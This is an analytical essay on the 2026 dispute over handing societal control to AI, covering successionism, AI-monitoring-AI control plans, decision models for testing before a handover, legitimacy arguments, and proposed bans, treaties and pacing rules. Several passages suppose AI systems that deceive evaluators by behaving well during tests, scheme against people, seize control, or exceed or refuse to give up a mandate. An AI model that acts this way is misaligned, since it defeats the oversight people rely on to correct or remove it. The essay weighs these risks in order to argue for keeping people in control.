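The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control and, in Mowshowitz's summary, use AI to monitor and control other AI systems. This would also help keep misaligned systems behind aligned ones and too weak to endanger the world. Barak doesn't think the current path will achieve this. His plan would need a cap on the rate of AI progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. If people can't find a way, advocates of a guardian can reply that his plan only works if AI progress is already slow enough to be safe.

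### Worthy successors

Successionists think that AI should eventually take humanity's place, and their argument does not depend on AI being good for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and would one day go their own way while humans faded away. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and reward, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for this succession and not resist it. He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

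There is a serious moral argument for handing over control. Most people don't think a mind matters less because of what it is made of. If machines could be wiser than people, love each other more and live richer lives, a future full of them might contain far more of what makes life worth living. Parents who insisted on controlling their adult children forever would wrong them, and humans might wrong their machines in the same way.

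Teslo discusses less cautious versions of the case. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis calls humans an "intermediary step" and compares them to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software. According to Teslo, Musk first became interested in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page. But Musk now says that if superintelligence reached other stars, humanity would have done very well as its "biological bootloader". Mills reports that Musk has also predicted that humans will become "like pet Labradors", although he supports linking human brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage. It is hard to tell from these remarks what Musk wants, since he could predict that people will become pets without wishing for it.

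Successionism depends above all on the premise that the machines would have lives that matter. If they had no experiences, a galaxy full of them might contain great feats of engineering but nobody to enjoy them. There is currently no reliable test for experience in a machine, and a system trained on human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any.

Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that people should disappear. Children usually inherit the world without killing their parents. A successionist could want machines to flourish elsewhere in the galaxy while humans kept governing themselves. Teslo writes that successionism doesn't seem to be popular, and that most of the people she has met want humanity to survive.

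### How many people want a handover

Support for a handover in general seems to be more common than successionism, but nobody knows how common. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. She thinks the view is even more common inside AI companies. This is one writer's estimate, made soon after she arrived in San Francisco, and the people who discussed the subject with her may not be typical.

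It is also unclear what they support. The lab employee Mills quotes called AI rule "not my preferred outcome", so he may not count as a supporter. Dean Ball, who calls the belief in a coming handover a "silent consensus", told her that it is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles but that people "don't always think it's good". A count of people who expect a handover would include many who dread it.

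Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular with the public. This is very plausible, but a useful poll would have to ask about particular forms of handover, since someone who would never accept an AI president might accept an AI that could order an evacuation. Politicians have begun to take a side. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said in November that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

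### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo published her essay on 11 November. Five days later, according to Parekh, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a larger audience, shortly before Anthropic went public. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said earlier that month he wanted people to have agency over the future.

On 22 November, two days after the release of the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In the same post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length, he said he found it hard to imagine people controlling a system 1,000 times smarter than they are. He believes a future with more human agency is possible, but that the industry would probably have to leave its default path to reach it.

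ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a second post from the next day, in which Wang said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all labs to use most of their compute to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. This might delay the loss of control that Wang fears, but it is not a method for controlling the system he described.

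Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will safely cede authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases they should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

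Unnamed sources can be right, and employees might lose their jobs for speaking openly. But the report does not say how many employees hold the view, or whether they think people should be able to take the authority back. It also says they believe humanity should surrender "some decision-making power", which could mean almost anything. Mowshowitz notes that he gives AI some whenever he uses it to write code. He also suspects that "top AI executives", Mills's term for the critics, mostly stands for a line that OpenAI likes to promote, though this is his inference, and Wang, whom Mills also quotes, works for Meta.

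Amodei responded the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will and said that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He said that if he favoured it he would say so, since he has publicly defended many unpopular views. He distinguished governance from automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. His view of that automation is mixed, and he would consider limits on using AI to build more powerful AI, for example. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control without making their products any different. All the companies involved are competing for customers and investors, and Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price that day, so everyone had a commercial reason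 to sound reassuring.

Axios stood by its report. In a follow-up that appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), people familiar with company discussions still said the belief was common at Anthropic. This doesn't contradict Amodei's denial, because a chief executive and his employees can disagree. But according to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024, has rejected handoverism and denied that there is a silent consensus for it.

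A slide that became public during a lawsuit seems to support Axios. It describes Anthropic's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz, apparently discussing the same slide, traces it to a 2023 presentation about the company's safety policy. He doubts it went through full corporate approval and says the words were not Amodei's. The slide shows that someone at Anthropic once wrote this, perhaps half in jest, but not that it was ever the company's plan.

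Williams published his reasons for doubting Amodei on 5 December. He thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover from his writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He also describes handoverism as mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has had a lot of influence at Anthropic. The opinions of colleagues and a movement are fairly weak evidence of what Amodei believes, so his own writing matters more.

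Mills lists several statements by Dario Amodei about giving AI more control. In February Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. Neither amounts to AI government as long as people can take the job back. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer, because it describes one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans, although he added that this could derive from human values. A system that decided everyone's income would be governing if nobody could overrule it. But the essay presents this economy only as a possibility, and Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

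Other statements support his denial. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a CBS interview from September, two months before the dispute, in which he suggested that elected governments might jointly oversee the technology. Mowshowitz, who is no admirer of the companies' plans, also finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams may still be right about what Amodei privately believes, but the public evidence favours believing him when he says he opposes AI government.

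Obsolete argues that in a democratic process, people would first be asked whether they wanted anyone to build such an AI, and that no one has asked them. This criticism would apply even if Amodei were completely sincere, because a company could oppose handing over power and still build, without permission, the system that would take it.

Mowshowitz makes a related objection to all the companies. He thinks most of their leaders know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. The only better plan he knows of is not building a superintelligence. Every other alternative looks to him either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. He has not proved that no other plan exists, and he says he would welcome a better one, but it is up to people like Wang, who reject a handover and expect superintelligence soon, to describe one.

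The resigned employee in Teslo's essay might agree with most of this, but he thinks it is too late to stop anyone from building a superintelligent AI.

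## The case against giving up control now

The employee may be right that somebody will build a superintelligence whatever the law says. But he can't be certain, and a precaution can be worth taking even if it will probably fail.

### When regulation is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that regulation proves futile and does nothing to prevent a disaster. If it does work, it cuts the probability of disaster by *q*. The disaster would cause a loss *L*, and the regulation costs *c*. Regulation then pays if

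(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that *L* is 1,000 and that regulation, if it works, cuts the probability of disaster by 0.1, say from 30 percent to 20. For someone who is 80 percent sure that regulation is futile (*p* = 0.8), its expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20. If its drawbacks amount to 5, regulation is worthwhile as long as *p* is below 0.95. If they amount to 50, it is worthwhile only if *p* is below 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

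The futility argument therefore needs more than evidence that regulation will probably fail. A rule that imposes little burden, such as a duty to report the results of safety tests, should be rejected as futile only if it is almost certain to fail. A moderate chance of failure might be enough to reject a more burdensome rule, such as a halt to AI development, but such a rule may also do more good. If a successful halt would cut the probability of disaster by 0.5, attempting one would be worth 100 even to someone who was 80 percent sure it would fail.

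The formula assumes that regulation at worst does nothing, but it could make things worse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause in AI development might backfire. It might drive the work underground or into less cooperative states. If it exempted national security, more of the work might move into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, leading to explosive progress once it ended. And a pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered.

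If regulation has a 20 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the chance of backfiring halves its expected benefit. That is a good reason to choose rules carefully, but it doesn't justify handing over control, which could also backfire.

### What delay costs

Regulation that slows AI down also delays its benefits. Bostrom thinks this delay does enormous harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

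In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, they could expect about 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching a superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

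It doesn't follow that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, though the simple model treats accepting and refusing it as equally good. The model also includes only two options, launching now or never.

In his more useful models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, but 2.5 percent of them die during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and research cuts it by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting is worthwhile because it reduces the risk by 4 percentage points, which is more than 2.5. After about three years, the risk has fallen to about 10 percent and another year would remove only 2 points, so people should launch then. They should wait much longer only if the risk starts very high and research reduces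 it at a moderate pace. If research makes almost no progress, launching at once is usually best in the model.

The 2.5 percent annual death rate is too high for short delays. The model assumes that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the same reasoning implies waiting about eight years, until the risk falls below 4 percent.

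The model also counts only people alive today. Anyone who cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent, far below 97 percent, could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. So the people making the decision may gain from a risk that most others would refuse.

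Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises developers to move quickly until they have a system ready to deploy, and then be prepared to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, to study it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause, because researchers would finally have the real system to work on. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than this reading suggests. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and when he posted the paper on a forum, he warned readers that it left out other important factors.

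A pause of this kind would be hard to arrange without regulation, because a developer that stopped alone could lose its lead within months. The pause would also keep people in charge of the decision to launch. An AI can develop medicines without governing anyone, so the deaths Bostrom counts result from delaying the technology, not from people keeping authority.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

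A country that gives authority to an AI it cannot remove cannot undo that decision the way it could repeal a bad tax. When a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more, it is often worth waiting, even if the decision looks good now. Economists call the benefit of waiting option value.

Suppose that AI rule has a 0.6 probability of turning out well, which is worth +100, and a 0.4 probability of turning out badly, which is worth −1,000. Keeping control is worth 0. The value of handing over now is

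0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −340

Now suppose that researchers could develop a test that passes 90 percent of good systems and 10 percent of bad ones. If people wait for the test and hand over control only to a system that passes, the value is

0.6 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 1,000 = +14

before subtracting the cost of the delay. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show how much depends on the test. If it passed more than 13.5 percent of bad systems, people would do better to keep control even when a system passed. And a dangerous system that recognised the test could behave well until it was over. This argument for waiting is therefore not a promise to hand over control later. If no good test ever appears, it recommends keeping control.

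With these stakes, handing control to an untested system is better than keeping it only if the chance that the system is good is above 91 percent. Some people will think 0.6 is too pessimistic an estimate of that chance, but even at 95 percent the test is useful, because it raises the value of a handover from 45 to about 80.

Bostrom also finds that testing is valuable in a model where the test is less reliable. Nobody knows at first whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. A system with a 20 percent risk fails each test 20 percent of the time, and researchers repeat the test whenever they have cut the risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed launch date. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

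Giving control even to a system that faithfully followed its makers' values could be a mistake. If Europe's rulers had given control to such a system in 1700, it might still be enforcing slavery. An essay from the research organisation Forethought raises the concern that AI systems could lock in twenty-first-century moral beliefs. It argues that any handover should be to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even if these differ a lot from what people do today.

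Letting the system change its values would avoid locking in mistaken ones, but it would make people more likely to hand control to a system that rules badly. The more freely it can change its values, the less a test before the handover reveals about how it will rule afterwards. People can also revise their moral beliefs if they stay in charge, as they did with slavery, although that took them far too long.

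### Losing control during the wait

Waiting keeps the choice open only if people are still in control when the wait ends. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. A dangerous system might seize control while people were still waiting for a better test.

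The example can include this danger. Let *r* be the probability that a dangerous system takes over during the wait, at a loss of 1,000. Waiting is then worth

14 × (1 − *r*) − 1,000 × *r*

If *r* is 10 percent, this comes to about −87, which is much better than −340. Handing over now is better only if *r* is above about 35 percent. The comparison also assumes that an immediate handover removes the danger, which is true only if the new ruler could stop every rival system.

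A commenter on *types of handoff to ais*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it may well be right to give up control even while there is a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming against people, because the alternatives are worse. This is correct in principle, since an untested ruler would be the smaller risk if *r* were 90 percent.

But *r* is not fixed. Amodei says that, to keep options open, Anthropic and other safety advocates have supported policies such as transparency laws, export controls on chips, and collecting data on how AI affects jobs. He says these are not enough, but if stronger measures cut *r* from 40 to 20 percent, waiting would become the better choice in the example. Someone who expects people to lose control soon therefore has a strong reason to support such measures before considering giving up control.

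### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Teslo writes that the lab employee called superintelligence unstoppable as casually as if he were talking about the tides. Unlike the tides, superintelligence can't happen unless investors pay for it, engineers work on it and governments allow it. If everyone who would like to stop believes that stopping is impossible, nobody will try, and the prediction will come true. Amodei makes the same point about the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

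The obvious reply is that competition would force companies to continue even if they were more hopeful. Whether this is true depends on what they stand to gain. Imagine two companies that can each race or hold back:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| A company that holds back gets | 10 | 0 |
| A company that races gets | 8 | 2 |

A company that thinks its rival has a 70 percent chance of holding back expects to get 7 by holding back and 6.2 by racing, so it holds back. If it thinks the chance is only 30 percent, it expects 3 by holding back and 3.8 by racing, so it races. Here fatalism decides the outcome. Two pessimistic companies will race even though both would have preferred that neither did, and each will conclude that it was right about the other.

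If a company that races alone gets 12 instead of 8, racing is better whatever the other company does, and more optimism won't change that. A fine of more than 2 for racing makes holding back the better choice in every case. But a legislature that considers the race unstoppable has no reason to introduce the fine. Fatalism can therefore do harm even when competition is too strong for any company to resist alone.

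It is not clear which version is closer to reality. The market pressure Ball describes in his Hyperdimensional essay resembles the second, but the heads of the leading companies say they don't want that outcome. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman, like Amodei, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Earlier in 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed calls for greater caution.

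Their companies have kept building more capable systems, so their statements may be worth little. They may also be sincere but unable to stop alone. Some people in the industry reportedly want an outside force to stop them for this reason. If so, the pressure to keep building is an argument for regulation, because a law can bind all the companies in a country at once.

Competition between countries is harder to restrain, but countries can still change each other's incentives through treaties, inspections and sanctions. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do, partly because governments acted to limit their spread. AI will probably be harder to restrain, since it brings profits that bombs don't. But the example shows that an arms race can be much slower than well-informed people expect.

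Predicting a disaster can also lead people to prevent it. Bareis and Ackerl, who study stories about catastrophic AI, argue that these stories already influence political decisions and make some policies hard to reverse. People become passive when they believe that nothing they do will matter, but fear of AI has evidently not made politicians passive, whether or not those policies are wise.

### A ruler that nobody can remove

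If a perfect test showed that an AI would rule well, much of the case for waiting would disappear, but the argument from legitimacy would remain. The columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of a *New York Times* column, asks Americans to imagine a red button. Pressing it would make China so advanced that Americans could barely understand the frontier of science and economics. They would get new medicines, cheap energy and long, comfortable lives, but could never take their power back. Most people who hesitate to press the button would still hesitate if they were sure that China would keep its side of the bargain.

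Castro reports that Amodei uses a comparison with autocracy to argue that efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. The comparison shows that if making better decisions gave an AI the right to rule, it would give a sufficiently clever autocrat the same right.

According to Rost, the philosopher David Estlund calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that her patient should stop smoking, but this doesn't give her the right to lock up his cigarettes. Rost also describes a 2016 court case about the same distinction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, to inform sentences but not to determine them. It also required warnings about the program's limitations.

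Yet much of the case against autocracy is that human autocrats are often ignorant, cruel or corrupt. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people has ever had the knowledge and virtue to rule over everyone else. As Rost notes, a superintelligence might have the knowledge. If it also had the virtue, the objection would have to be to its having such power at all, even if it used it well.

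Philip Pettit's theory of freedom provides one objection to giving up control now. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their life, even if that power is never used. The classic example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave is still not free, because he can live as he likes only while the master allows it. Rost points out that, by this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people if they had no effective way to challenge its decisions.

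Under the standard of non-domination, a superintelligence that could overpower every government would dominate people even if it held no office and only answered questions about chemistry. Pettit's theory therefore counts at least as much against building such a system as against putting it in charge. Rost adds that the usual remedy for domination is to reform an institution, for example by replacing its officials or limiting its powers, but no reform removes the gap in ability that gives a superintelligence its power.

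The Irish philosopher John Danaher makes a related argument about much simpler systems in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand the process behind them. Algocracy, or rule by algorithm, makes this harder when citizens can't follow the algorithms, even if the decisions are good. Danaher sees no easy solution, because rejecting the algorithms could mean giving up their benefits. The problem therefore begins long before superintelligence, and having a human official sign every decision does not solve it.

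Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to AI rule. In Rost's summary, Raz thinks an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. Most people treat a weather service this way, and the same reasoning could justify following an AI's flood warnings.

Rost doubts that the approach would work for a superintelligence with broad powers. People would not know how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics they used to judge it. People can see whether a flood has come, but a government that has run the economy for 30 years can always claim that any other would have done worse.

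### Whether people could consent to AI rule

If 60 percent of voters in a fair national referendum chose to be ruled by an AI, that would be far better than a company imposing one. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the claim that deciding an AI's values democratically could prevent illegitimate coercion. It describes the AI as only the means of possible coercion, so the people who chose its rules are still responsible for them. With a vote, those people would at least be the citizens.

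But the vote would also bind the 40 percent who voted against AI rule and everyone born later. In a democracy, the losing side has reason to accept the result partly because it can win the next election. If there is no next election, it loses that reason. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. A people that voted itself permanently out of power would do the same, and would also give up its children's freedom.

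People do make some irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney or having a child. Countries also restrict their future choices. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But that rule protects later generations' ability to govern themselves, which irrevocable AI rule would take away. The German rule also depends on judges and police officers who are citizens themselves, and a determined enough people could replace the whole constitution.

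According to fiduciary theory, one of the schools of thought Rost discusses, rulers hold power as trustees who must act in the people's interest and whose authority the people can revoke. The theory does not require people to choose their rulers. But under the theory, a referendum would not be enough to make AI rule legitimate if nobody could reverse the result.

In an emergency, the Senate of ancient Rome could appoint a dictator with almost unlimited power for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. But Rost points out that a Roman dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, cared about his reputation and could expect consequences if he stayed. A superintelligence given a six-month term would leave only if it wanted to or if people had a way to shut it down that it could not evade.

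Even a limited mandate might grow through repeated democratic decisions to delegate more power to the AI. The AI might also exceed its mandate in a crisis, and if its intervention worked, people would probably approve it afterwards.

Consent can therefore justify giving an AI a lot of work and even some authority, as long as people can take both back in practice. Consent to permanent rule is much harder to defend. It might be excusable if the only alternative were everyone's death, which is what the lab employee fears most. But voters would need good evidence that these were the only two options, and they would have to get it from someone other than the AI about to take power.

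## The case for acting before such a system exists

The lab employee's choice between AI rule and death leaves out the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence. Many supporters of prevention accept that no law could stop a finished superintelligence. They want the law to apply earlier, to the people who would build one, their employers and the owners of the machines they need.

With current methods, a developer needs skilled researchers, huge amounts of data and electricity, and tens of thousands of specialised chips to build such a system, so a government can stop the project by withholding any one of these. But it has to withhold that resource from everyone for as long as the danger lasts.

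In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. He counts it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in making AI safe and the ability to tell how risky a system is. Restraint matters most when the other two are weak, since a company that can't make a system safe, or can't tell whether it has, can still decline to build it.

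### Banning superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares outline a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone with more than a handful of advanced AI chips, which they suggest setting at eight of the best chips of 2024, would have to keep them where international inspectors could monitor them. The treaty would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient ways of training AI. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored every warning, the treaty's members would have to be ready to destroy it, even though that could start a war.

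Possessing more chips than the limit would trigger the treaty, so nobody would have to define or recognise superintelligence. Because nobody knows where the danger begins, the limit is low enough that many university departments would exceed it. The treaty's weakness is political, since it would work only if the United States, China and most other countries with chips accepted it and then enforced it against the rest.

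The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable. He would still let companies build powerful tools that lack one of the three properties. His plan includes hard limits on compute, of about 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy, the second limit would allow a million copies to work at once, compared with the several hundred million Karnofsky feared.

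The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist (Common Dreams, 2026). The pause may matter more than the ban because it covers systems whose abilities nobody has measured yet. The ban applies to systems that "match or exceed" people, so somebody has to measure an existing system before enforcing it, and by then it may be too late.

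Ro Khanna, another member of Congress, has called for a ban on AI that improves itself, with criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). An inspector could look for self-improvement in a company's code and records without deciding how intelligent the AI is. But engineers at every AI company already use AI to write code, so it would be hard to define where the offence begins.

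Any such law will be hard to pass while Donald Trump is president. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after the November elections, so even with all their votes, a bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects more from smaller measures with support in both parties, such as export controls and protection for whistleblowers.

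### Limiting how far AI gets ahead of people

OpenAI would allow superintelligence but limit how far its capabilities exceed people's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first, it would mostly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do.

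The measure they favour, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

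A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of the company's models on its internal code. The third column below converts these scores into typical probabilities, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

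| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown, but he expects further transformative abilities |

Small improvements in the score have brought large changes in what models can do, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to current methods of checking a model's written reasoning.

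A limit on perplexity would have some advantages for a regulator. Developers track perplexity while they train a model, so a company could stop a run before it crossed the limit. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR who prefers it to compute for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

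But perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the first stage of training. Afterwards companies teach their models to reason through problems and use tools, which can make them far more capable without improving the score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed almost everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025.

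Companies are also hard to compare because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no scores from other labs are available. A company could even stay within a limit by choosing its data carefully. For example, a model that had seen little code would do badly on OpenAI's test even if it were extremely good at designing viruses. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a good score does not prove accuracy. This objection matters less for a safety limit, since a dangerous system can be wrong about many things.

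The larger gap is that OpenAI has proposed a kind of limit without setting one. In its statement, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

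OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in 2023, when its *governance of superintelligence* proposed an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It also suggested tracking compute and energy use, and argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then. Altman and Brockman now write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. It will be hard to hold them to that commitment until somebody specifies the details.

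### Slowing development down

Hours before OpenAI's statement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants them to slow down enough to do so. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the principles in detail:

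1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it, use it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed third parties test and audit the models. If a risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
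4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can block them.

The 90-day wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first model takes eight months to build, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. Five generations would take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 15.5 months. Four waits would stretch this to about 27 months. After that, the rule would allow only about four generations a year, no matter how quickly the models worked. The real delay would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

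Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of this wait on itself. During that time, it will use a new model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. In the same example, this would add less than two months. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The article also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

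Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only the company knows the original date, and it alone decides when it is ready to resume. The post still accepts that some date moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It gives less credit to the 14-day rule, under which Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

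Some critics think the legal version is also too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reports. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises any scheme that lets a company proceed once it has convinced auditors that its model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge, without knowing how well the brakes work.

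Amodei's plan partly answers this, because the agency could block training as well as release. But Westover also objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If he is right, an honest agency would have to refuse every such model, and pacing would become a ban. A less honest agency would approve dangerous models on weak evidence.

The table puts the six proposals side by side.

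| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Owning more than about eight advanced chips | Keep the chips under international monitoring | Treaty members, by force if necessary | The great powers have to agree |
| Aguirre's plan | Compute above fixed limits | Stay below them | Governments, partly through controls in the chips | Better algorithms need less compute |
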